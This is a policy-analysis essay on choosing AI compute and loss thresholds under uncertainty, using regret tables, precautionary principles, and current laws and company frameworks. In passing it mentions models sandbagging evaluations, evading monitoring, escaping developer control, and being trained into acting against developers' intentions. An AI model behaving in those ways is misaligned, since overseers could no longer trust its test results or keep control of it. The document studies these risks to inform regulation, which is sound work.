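Rudner assumed that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses, and Jeffrey replied that they could report probabilities. Manski offers a third option for when no probability is credible. Researchers would report every theory that the evidence leaves open, society would decide how good or bad each outcome is, and officials would choose a policy without accepting any one theory.

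Reporting a range doesn't remove inductive risk entirely, because somebody still has to decide which assumptions are credible, and Manski accepts that credibility is subjective. Dismissing the steepest curve as unrealistic may cause a miss, and keeping every imaginable curve may cause a false alarm. A range does make the value judgement smaller, because the forecaster only has to decide what to leave out.

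### Worst cost and largest regret

A policymaker without probabilities can choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is the *minimax cost* rule, usually called maximin in the literature, where outcomes are measured as benefits instead of costs. Alternatively, the policymaker can minimise the largest possible *regret*, which is the cost of a choice minus the cost of the choice that would have been best given what happened. The cost ratio R is already a ratio of two regrets.

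Suppose a regulator is considering three policies for models above some compute threshold: a strict rule that keeps most of them off the market, a rule that requires testing before release, and no rule. The models will turn out to be either harmful or harmless. In arbitrary units, the costs and regrets are:

| Policy | Cost if harmful | Cost if harmless | Regret if harmful | Regret if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
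| Strict rule | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Testing | 30 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| No rule | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The worst cost is 20 under the strict rule, 30 under testing and 100 under no rule, so a regulator who minimises the worst cost chooses the strict rule. The largest regrets, in the same order, are 20, 10 and 80, so a regulator who minimises the largest regret chooses testing.

If the models are harmful with probability p, the expected cost is 20 for the strict rule, 5 + 25p for testing and 100p for no rule. Testing has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 7% and 60%. Experts who put p at 10% and at 50% can therefore agree on testing without settling their disagreement. Anyone who puts p at 3% should prefer no rule, and anyone who puts it at 70% should prefer the strict rule.

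Minimising the worst cost can be wasteful because it ignores how much a policy saves when things go well. If testing cost 21 in the harmful case and nothing in the harmless case, the regulator would still choose the strict rule, giving up 20 units in the harmless case to save 1 in the harmful case. Sunstein imagines a technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or $10 million in net losses, with unknown probabilities. A regulator who looked only at the worst case would ban it.

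Regret takes these forgone benefits into account and also works with a range of probabilities. When there are only two options and R is known, minimising the largest regret means using the midpoint of the range. If p lies between 2% and 30% and R is 9, the midpoint of 16% is above the bar of 10%, so the regulator should treat the model as dangerous.

Manski shows that when a decision depends on a test, regret equals the probability of an error multiplied by the loss it causes. He prefers this measure to the conventional limits on statistical errors, which don't account for how much harm each error does. For the strong hacking test described earlier, with R at 9, a regulator who doesn't know what share of models is capable can minimise the largest possible regret by setting the cutoff at about 0.94. The test then misses about 2% of capable models and flags about 17.5% of incapable ones. The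 regret per model is about 0.175 times the loss from one false alarm, whether the model is capable or not.

That cutoff, 0.94, is lower than the 1.5 that was best when 10% of models were capable. If the share is 10%, the errors made using 0.94 are as bad as about 175 false alarms per 1,000 models, compared with 120 using 1.5. Choosing a cutoff by regret is therefore a poor substitute for using the base rate when someone knows it.

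Another weakness of minimising regret is that the answer depends on the most extreme outcomes the regulator treats as credible. If the cost of testing in the harmful case rises above 40, because more harm gets past the tests than expected, the largest regret for testing exceeds 20 and the regulator switches to the strict rule. Someone who wanted the strict rule would only need to propose a bad enough scenario. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about reasoning like Pascal's wager, and calculating regret doesn't resolve it.

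Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the decision. Suppose somebody proposes a total ban, which would cost 5 if the models are harmful and 60 if they are harmless. The lowest possible cost in the harmful case falls from 20 to 5, so the largest regret for testing rises to 25 while the strict rule's stays at 20. The regulator now prefers the strict rule to testing, although the costs of both are the same as before. A regulator should therefore check whether adding or removing options that have no chance of adoption changes the choice.

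Where policymakers can divide a population, Manski recommends considering a mixture of policies so that they don't rely on only one. In the original example, applying the strict rule to 20% of models and testing to the other 80% lowers the largest regret from 10 to 8. A mixture suits medicine, where each patient's treatment mostly affects that patient. It suits AI less well because one dangerous model under the weaker rule might do most of the harm, and developers under the strict rule would reasonably complain of unfair treatment.

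### Weak and strong precaution

Environmental regulators have long had to decide before scientists could establish the odds, and many appeal to the *precautionary principle*, which has no single definition. The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, states facing serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote in 1998, is stronger. Under this version, people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even if the causes are not fully established, and the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes an activity.

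Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, a regulator can't refuse to require tests merely because nobody has proved that models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can break into a bank. Under the strong form, the developer has to show that its model can't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that the regulator can set a standard lower than absolute proof. Placing the burden of proof on developers also gives them a reason to test their models. If they can sell a model until someone proves it dangerous, they may prefer not to look for dangers.

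*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) calls the weak form of the principle a truism, though a useful one when people demand certainty before they will act. Sunstein's main target is a strong version, under which officials must regulate any activity that might endanger people or nature, even on speculative evidence and at high cost. He objects that regulation creates such risks too. Suppose a new model might help criminals attack hospitals but might also find flaws in hospital software before criminals do. Releasing and withholding it both create a possible risk to patients. Testing it for three months before release would leave any such flaws unfixed for that time. The strong version therefore forbids all three options, even though two of them are precautions.

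Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. Losses bother them more than missed gains, and a vivid danger distracts them from a familiar one. An official who has just read about a break-in by an AI model may not think about the break-ins that a better model could have prevented.

Defenders reply that few people hold a principle this extreme. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the harm from regulating is often much smaller than the harm from not regulating. That is true of many environmental cases, but it doesn't help with the hospitals, where both risks are serious.

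The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a better reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Critics say that the weak form of the principle is trivial and the strong form incoherent, and Steel thinks earlier defenders did not fully answer them. Some had proposed a minimum standard of evidence before the principle applies, but he points out that a precaution's own side effects may meet that standard too. His solution is *proportionality*, which means matching the strength of a precaution to the plausibility and severity of the threat. It has two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

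The version "if there is some evidence that an activity could cause serious harm, stop it" could be used to ban training models above a compute threshold. The ban fails the consistency requirement if there is also some evidence that stopping would cause serious harm, by leaving hospitals without tools to find flaws. A two-week test before release probably passes, because there is little evidence that such a short delay would cause serious harm. If a one-week test gives the same protection, the efficiency requirement favours it.

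Steel's approach requires advocates of a precaution to apply the same evidential standard to its side effects as to the harm it is meant to prevent. A regulator who acts on a 5% chance that a model is dangerous must also consider a 5% chance that the rule will cause comparable harm. The decision still isn't automatic, because people can disagree about what counts as serious harm or as some evidence of it.

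Steel also defends precaution on historical grounds, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Governments repeatedly delayed action on hazards such as asbestos, and the results were serious. When he examined supposed cases of excessive caution, he found that many involved no regulation at all, and that most of the others involved limited measures that were easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Sunstein cites opposing cases, such as the resistance to genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which he thinks has aged badly. The history supports early measures that are easy to withdraw more than it supports bans.

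### When worst-case reasoning is apt

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006, adapting conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. Sunstein quotes his example of a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it is sensible to choose the gamble with the milder worst outcome. Gardiner holds that worst-case reasoning is apt when four conditions hold:

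- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

Compute forecasts only sometimes come with reliable probabilities. When forecasters extrapolate test scores a short way, they can check their intervals against the results, and some of those intervals have been about right. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting whether an ability that no small model shows will appear at a hundred times the compute. Forecasts of how much damage such an ability would do are even less reliable.

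The condition that the possible gains matter little roughly holds for two weeks of testing, which costs a large developer a small part of a model's value. It fails for a long ban on training, because the public could lose new medicines, cheaper services and better defences against the same attacks. Sunstein makes this objection to worst-case reasoning about AI in general, arguing that eliminating the worst scenarios would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

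The condition about unacceptable outcomes excludes many ordinary misses. A stolen database is harmful, but people accept that kind of risk whenever they use the internet. An attack that shut down hospitals across a country would be a better candidate, and it is fairly realistic, since models have already broken into real companies' systems. Human extinction is clearly unacceptable, but experts disagree about whether any known route from a large training run to extinction is realistic. This matters because, as Hopster notes, scholars of the precautionary principle agree that a far-fetched threat does not justify precaution.

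Gardiner's conditions therefore support precautions against severe misuse only when the precautions sacrifice little and the models are well beyond the range of reliable forecasts. Critics would say this makes his principle trivial, since hardly anyone objects to a precaution against disaster that sacrifices almost nothing. Steel adds that several other decision rules recommend the same choice in such easy cases, so Gardiner's principle offers little guidance once precautions require larger sacrifices. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that any single rule captures what cautious people do.

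For the harder cases, Sunstein suggests a rough comparison that doesn't need probabilities, in which officials ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and how much they would lose by avoiding it. If a testing rule costs $50 million and the worst attack it could prevent would cost $20 billion, the rule is worth having as long as it reduces the chance of that attack by more than a quarter of a percentage point. People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether the reduction is larger than that.

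*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for worst-case reasoning, which may also explain some of the disagreement about it. Some people decide pessimistically because they don't know the odds. Others would give extra weight to the worst outcomes even if they knew the odds. If better forecasts show that the danger is unlikely, the first group should become less cautious, but the second may hardly change.

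### Acting now or waiting for evidence

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report presents California's law on advanced AI as a partial solution, because the law requires companies to disclose evidence that can inform later rules.

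When people expect to learn more, an option they can reverse has extra value over one they can't, and a simple comparison of expected costs leaves this out. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 and called the extra value *quasi-option value*. For example, a government unsure how best to use a rainforest has a reason to wait, because it can still fell the forest later but couldn't restore it afterwards.

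Suppose the costs of the strict rule and of having no rule, discussed earlier, are spread evenly over ten years. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that the models are harmful, and that a study will show after one year whether they are.

| Policy | Cost if harmful | Cost if harmless | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule for ten years | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| No rule for ten years | 100 | 0 | 30 |
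| No rule for one year, then decide | 28 | 0 | 8.4 |
| Strict rule for one year, then decide | 20 | 2 | 7.4 |

If the only alternative is a strict rule that nobody can repeal, the regulator should wait for the study. Waiting leads to a loss of 28 in the harmful case (10 from a year of harm and 18 from nine years of the strict rule) and no loss in the harmless case. But a strict rule that ends if the study clears the models is slightly better than waiting. The extra credit should therefore go to whichever option officials can reverse, even when that option is a strict rule.

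Temporary rules sometimes become permanent, because agencies defend them and companies that have already paid to comply may not want competitors who can avoid that expense. If there is more than about an 8% chance that the one-year rule will stay in force even though the models are harmless, waiting is the better choice. This is the danger of early action in the evidence dilemma. But inaction can also become entrenched, as companies come to depend on products that a later rule would restrict. If officials are as likely to fail to adopt a needed rule after the study as to fail to repeal an unneeded one, the temporary rule is again the better choice.

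Waiting can be the worse choice if developers publish the models' weights during the year of study, because a later rule may then prevent little of the harm. The cost of waiting in the harmful case then rises from 28 towards 100. Waiting is also pointless if it brings no new evidence. A regulator who waits for developers' test results but doesn't require developers to report them may have learned nothing a year later. That policy is then the same as having no rule, with an expected cost of 30.

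Sunstein points out that officials usually can't calculate whether delay would do more good than harm, because the calculation requires the same information whose absence makes delay attractive. They can still match their response to the strength of the evidence. In his 2003 article, he suggested that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. For a new model, a poor but improving score on a hacking test could lead to more tests, a few successful attacks could lead to a report to the regulator, and reliable success could lead to limits on release.

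Another way to wait is to let developers proceed and deal with harm afterwards. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, favours rules for specific uses of AI and examining how to redress harm when it occurs. This approach avoids burdening harmless models and suits damage that a court can trace and a company can pay for, such as damage from a faulty loan decision. It works badly when criminals cause the harm anonymously or when the damage exceeds what the developer could pay.

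Evidence about AI goes out of date, which also limits how long it makes sense to wait for more. Efficiency is rising about sixfold a year, so a two-year study of onset compute will describe methods that developers have already replaced. Waiting three months for results on the newest models is easier to justify than waiting two years for a definitive study of old ones.

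## Compute thresholds in law and in company commitments

Legislators set compute thresholds, mostly at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, before experts could agree on how likely forecasting errors were or how much harm they would do. Crossing a threshold obliges the developer to notify officials, run tests or publish information, but doesn't make the model illegal. The burden of a false alarm depends on which of these duties applies.

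### What the legal thresholds trigger

Under the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so poses systemic risk. According to Heim and Koessler, the developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

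A developer whose model crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users and the quality of its training data. Crossing the threshold therefore shifts the burden of proof from the Commission to the developer.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Companies training models above that threshold had to tell the government about their plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but some states adopted the 10²⁶ threshold.

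California's advanced AI law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

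These laws also have to specify which computation counts toward the threshold. California includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests the same. Heim and Koessler advised against this in 2024, because fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining and many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Developers have since begun using much more compute for reinforcement learning, which weakens the first reason.

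### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a poor measure of risk but think it is the best one for deciding which models need further scrutiny. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when no capability test is possible. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without learning how the model works. A developer can't easily reduce compute without weakening the model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

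Capability tests are more informative than compute thresholds, but they come later and are easier to manipulate. A company can choose tests that its model does badly on, and a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Even an honest tester has trouble proving that a model lacks a capability.

They conclude that crude measures should trigger only light, provisional duties, and that stricter duties need higher thresholds. The cost ratio R supports the same conclusion, because it is larger for a duty that does little harm when imposed by mistake. Under the invented forecast of onset compute, the threshold should be 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a duty with an R of 99 and 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a duty with an R of 3, and a single law could sensibly include both.

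Other regulators already screen this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. Users are easy to count, and the threshold identifies the platforms where a problem would affect the most people, though crossing it does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute thresholds from capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A capability threshold refers to what a model can do, such as breaking into a company's network unaided. A risk threshold refers to the probability and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's annual risk of death to a member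 of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Compute thresholds only select models for examination. In principle, the decision to train or release a model should be based on a risk threshold, because harm is what people care about. But estimates of the risk from AI are still very unreliable, and a company that must stay below a risk threshold has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend basing these decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and using risk thresholds to help choose them.

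Suppose a society will accept at most a 0.1% yearly chance that a given model leads to a billion-dollar cyberattack. Analysts estimate that a model able to break into networks unaided would raise that chance by 2 percentage points. Safeguards that prevent 90% of attacks would leave 0.2%, twice the limit, so a model that reaches this capability threshold needs safeguards that prevent at least 95%. Unlike the analysts' estimate, the 0.1% limit is a choice that requires weighing the harm against the model's benefits and the cost of the safeguards. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make that choice.

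### How a follow-up test makes a low threshold affordable

Suppose that 50 models lie above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and 5 of them have a dangerous capability. If the regulator restricts all 50, 45 of the restrictions are false alarms. If it first gives each model a test that is right 90% of the time and restricts only those that test positive, it will on average have 4.5 false alarms and miss 0.5 dangerous models.

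If R is 9, meaning a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the errors that remain after testing are as bad as 9 false alarms, compared with 45 without the test. The test is therefore worth running as long as testing one model is less than 72% as bad as a false alarm. About 1 in 82 of the models that pass is still dangerous, so clearing them is a mistake only if a miss is more than 81 times as bad as a false alarm.

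The test also changes where the threshold should be. Suppose that 10 of the 50 models lie above 10²⁶ FLOP, that 3 of those 10 are capable, and that a test costs 5% as much as a false alarm. Adding up the errors and the testing gives the following totals:

| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Total cost at R = 9, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict every model above 10²⁶ | 7 | 2 | 25 |
| Restrict every model above 10²⁵ | 45 | 0 | 45 |
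| Test every model above 10²⁶, restrict those that fail | 0.7 | 2.3 | 21.9 |
| Test every model above 10²⁵, restrict those that fail | 4.5 | 0.5 | 11.5 |

The higher threshold is better without a test, but the lower one is much better with a test, because it covers two more capable models and the test exempts most of the harmless ones. Without a test, a regulator should lower the threshold only if R is above 19, but with the test an R of about 3.2 is enough.

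This advantage disappears if testing is too burdensome or misses too many capable models. The lower threshold is no longer the better one for testing once the loss from each test exceeds about 31% of the loss from a false alarm. If the test catches only half of the capable models, perhaps because testers limit how long an agent may work, the total for the last row rises to 29.5, and the regulator would do better to restrict everything above 10²⁶ FLOP without testing.

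The EU's rules resemble the last row of the table, because a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must evaluate it and may then argue for an exemption. California's law has no test that releases a developer from its duties, but those duties mostly involve publishing and reporting, so a false alarm does much less harm.

### How a fixed threshold ages

When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The American threshold was meant to capture the next generation of models, whose abilities nobody could yet check, while the European one also covered existing models such as GPT-4. They saw advantages in both, since a threshold above the current frontier focuses attention on the few models most likely to surprise people, and a lower one lets officials check what companies say about existing models.

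Those descriptions go out of date as methods improve. On the invented forecast, if efficiency rises sixfold a year, the chance that a model trained with exactly the threshold amount has the capability changes as follows:

| | Trained at 10²⁵ FLOP | Trained at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.6% | 24% |
| After one year | 15% | 65% |
| After two years | 53% | 93% |

At first, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP suits a legislature that considers a miss about three times as bad as a false alarm. A year later, even if no legislator has changed their mind or cast a vote, the same threshold suits one that considers a false alarm nearly twice as bad as a miss.

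To keep the chance at 24%, the legislature would have to lower the threshold sixfold every year, from 10²⁶ FLOP to 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. The law would then cover much smaller companies, for which testing is a heavier burden. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $139 million and 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $4 million.

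Heim and Koessler expected this dilemma and did not think that regulators should always lower a threshold as fast as efficiency rises. Defenders may learn to use the same models to repair software, so a given ability may do less harm in two years than it does today. Officials may also find that models just above the threshold are harmless, which is a reason to raise it. Cheaper chips, however, let more companies train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP without making that model any more dangerous. A regulator who raises the threshold to spare those companies should acknowledge accepting more risk in exchange for a lighter burden.

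Alternatively, a threshold could move automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest training run so far. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but the threshold can move in the wrong direction. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, an automatic threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP rises to 4 × 10²⁶ in a year. By then, the threshold that keeps the chance at 24% is 24 times lower.

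Regular review is slower but can consider evidence on both sides. The Commission can amend the EU threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. Heim and Koessler suggested considering a change at least every couple of months. At a sixfold yearly gain, the equivalent compute falls by about a quarter in two months, so a yearly review will usually be well behind.

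### The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP in Congress

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. The draft classifies models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft combines this low threshold with a demanding standard for stopping a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the developer and its frontier models. They would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk they find of the kinds listed in the bill.

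The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

Anthropic's public case for the bill concerns the bill's policies as a whole more than the choice of 10²⁵ as a threshold. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who described the draft as a translation of proposals Anthropic had promoted for months and said it did not contain everything the company wants in law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended federal legislation by pointing to biological attacks, mass job losses and loss of human control, all of which would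 make a miss very harmful.

The best factual argument for the lower figure is McCandlish's December disclosure about the compute behind Claude. A threshold at 10²⁶ would have left out some of the most capable models in the world. In California, Anthropic could release one of them without publishing the report required for a new frontier model, although it would still have its other duties if it had trained a model above the threshold.

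McCandlish also warned against rules based on compute alone, and the disclosure supports that warning. If developers can reach the frontier below 10²⁶ FLOP this year, they may do so below 10²⁵ before long. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, so the developers did not just move compute to an uncounted stage. backslashN considers the low figure very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since a dangerous training run might fit on a cluster too small to attract attention.

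Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, is less alarmed, pointing out that McCandlish said "most" models and that the strongest ones, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may have used more compute. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Nesov supposes, and new methods are about three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would then still be useful for the most dangerous abilities, though probably not for much longer.

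David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for a different reason. In October he wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he repeated the argument in late November. Leading models use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Large companies can absorb the expense of compliance more easily than small ones, so rules meant for the frontier would protect the largest companies from competition.

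The hundredfold gap may be right for the largest training runs, but McCandlish's figures suggest that it is less than tenfold for many frontier models. Sacks's claim about the future is better supported. At the chip prices assumed above, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford, and the price will probably fall.

Sacks and Anthropic disagree mostly about who should pay for checking models' capabilities. They may also disagree about how likely a missed capability is, since Sacks treats models just above 10²⁵ as less capable systems that don't need these rules, while under the draft evaluators would check them. They do not clearly disagree about how bad a missed capability would be. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would relieve small companies, but it would also exempt efficient models from large ones. A revenue test like California's would still cover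 those models, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. The draft lets developers pay the evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Using public funding instead would relieve small companies without creating either exemption.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates criticized the bill from the other side, arguing that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. The advocates object to the standard for blocking a model, which involves a different cost ratio from the standard for examining one. Suppose that blocking a model for a month costs the public $100 million and would prevent an attack costing $1 billion. The extra cost of a miss is $900 million and that of a false alarm is $100 million, so R is 9 and the government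 should block the model when the probability of the attack exceeds 10%. If courts took "foreseeable" and "imminent" to mean more likely than not, the government would have to wait until the probability exceeded 50%, as though both errors were equally bad. A low compute threshold would then do little good, because the government could not block a model even if evaluators found a 30% chance of an attack.

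### Buffers in effective compute

Companies have tried to keep the compute thresholds in their own rules from becoming outdated by adjusting for improvements in training methods. *Effective compute* is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without those improvements. If training a model takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its methods are twice as efficient as those of a reference model, its effective compute is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

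In early 2024, Anthropic's policy called for new safety tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and for a sixfold buffer between the level at which tests should signal danger and the level at which a model would be dangerous. Because the buffer was larger than the interval between tests, a model that narrowly passed one test could not become dangerous before the next, provided the company had judged the danger level correctly. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

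A sixfold buffer is a cost margin of 0.78 orders of magnitude. If a company's estimate of the danger level has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, the buffer corresponds to an R of about 6.5. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. At that rate, a model line passes through a fourfold interval in about five months and uses up a sixfold buffer in about seven.

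Heim and Koessler suggested a similar buffer for legal thresholds, of about one order of magnitude, to allow for improvements to a finished model. Earlier research had found that such improvements could match the effect of using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. But Heim and Koessler did not expect these gains to let a model catch up with one pretrained on orders of magnitude more compute. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a worse pretraining loss, which suggests that they underestimated reinforcement learning.

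When analysts calculate effective compute from pretraining loss, it also leaves out most of what reinforcement learning adds. The summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic introduced a version of the index that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, and was using it to track its models by 2026. This version reflects gains from reinforcement learning, and the company can include its private tests. But a company can't score a model before it exists, so it still needs a forecast to decide how securely to train the model.

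### OpenAI's common limits and Kaplan's objections

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would use pretraining loss to limit training, a stronger use than deciding which models to test. Developers would commit not to cross a shared limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then agree on a new limit and milestone (central passage quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

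Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and warns that "we may not be testing for them today". This supports caution when missing a dangerous ability would do serious harm and tests can't rule out a miss. If the new abilities turn out to be harmless, the limit will have delayed useful models with no safety benefit. Developers could still end the delay by reaching the milestone, and work towards it would be valuable whether or not the abilities are harmful.

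A loss limit should go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, because better pretraining methods lower the loss and bring a model closer to the limit even if it uses no more compute. But Kaplan replied in December that loss has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, so a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. A developer could also avoid the limit, with almost no downside, by changing its training to worsen the measured loss without making the model worse.

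Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of teaching models to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. If so, a rule meant to prevent one kind of miss could make another kind more harmful. Lorica notes that developers could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

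If Ivanov's results for open-weight models also held for the leading companies, capping loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. The results might not hold if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the remaining methods.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose that two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 117. One company splits the passage into 130 tokens and reports a loss of 0.90, and the other splits it into 180 and reports 0.65. A rule that stops models with a loss below 0.70 would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, and OpenAI employees were quick to say that such adjustments are easy. The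 companies would still have to measure their models on the same text.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports a limit despite these problems. Its example of manipulation is a model that never produces the letter Z. The model might be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that trained its models to predict several tokens at once and could claim good technical reasons for doing so. Larsen and colleagues therefore want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's article does not provide for.

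Larsen and colleagues worry more that, while a limit holds, researchers could keep discovering better algorithms without using them in a large training run. If somebody steals the algorithms, or a company abandons the limit, capabilities could rise quickly and undo much of the delay. Larsen and colleagues think the delay would probably still be worthwhile, but they would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well.

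Kaplan's alternative is to keep tracking loss and add three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would catch both o3 and GPT-4.5, but it would also produce more false alarms if exceeding any one of the four limits were enough to stop a model. Suppose each measure wrongly flags 5% of harmless models and the errors are independent. At least one measure would then flag about 19% of harmless models. Requiring at least two measures to agree would reduce this to about 1.4%, but would miss a model that was dangerous in only one respect.

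A restriction on research needs a definition of the research it covers, and here too somebody has to choose which error to risk. Westover and Sheffield say they prefer false positives when defining capabilities work, and would rather restrict some harmless projects than miss research that advances capabilities. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 proposed projects would advance capabilities. A narrow definition covers 12 of them and 2 harmless projects, while a broad one covers 19 of them and 16 harmless projects. The broad definition catches 7 more projects that would advance capabilities but restricts 14 more harmless ones, so it is better if missing a project that would advance capabilities is more than twice as bad as restricting a harmless one.

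That may be a modest requirement if the missed project is a major advance in training methods. It is harder to meet if many of the 14 harmless projects are safety research, such as work on monitoring models, because the slowdown is supposed to give that research time to catch up. An appeals panel that could release such projects within a week would reduce the harm from the broad definition, much as a follow-up test reduces the harm from a low compute threshold.
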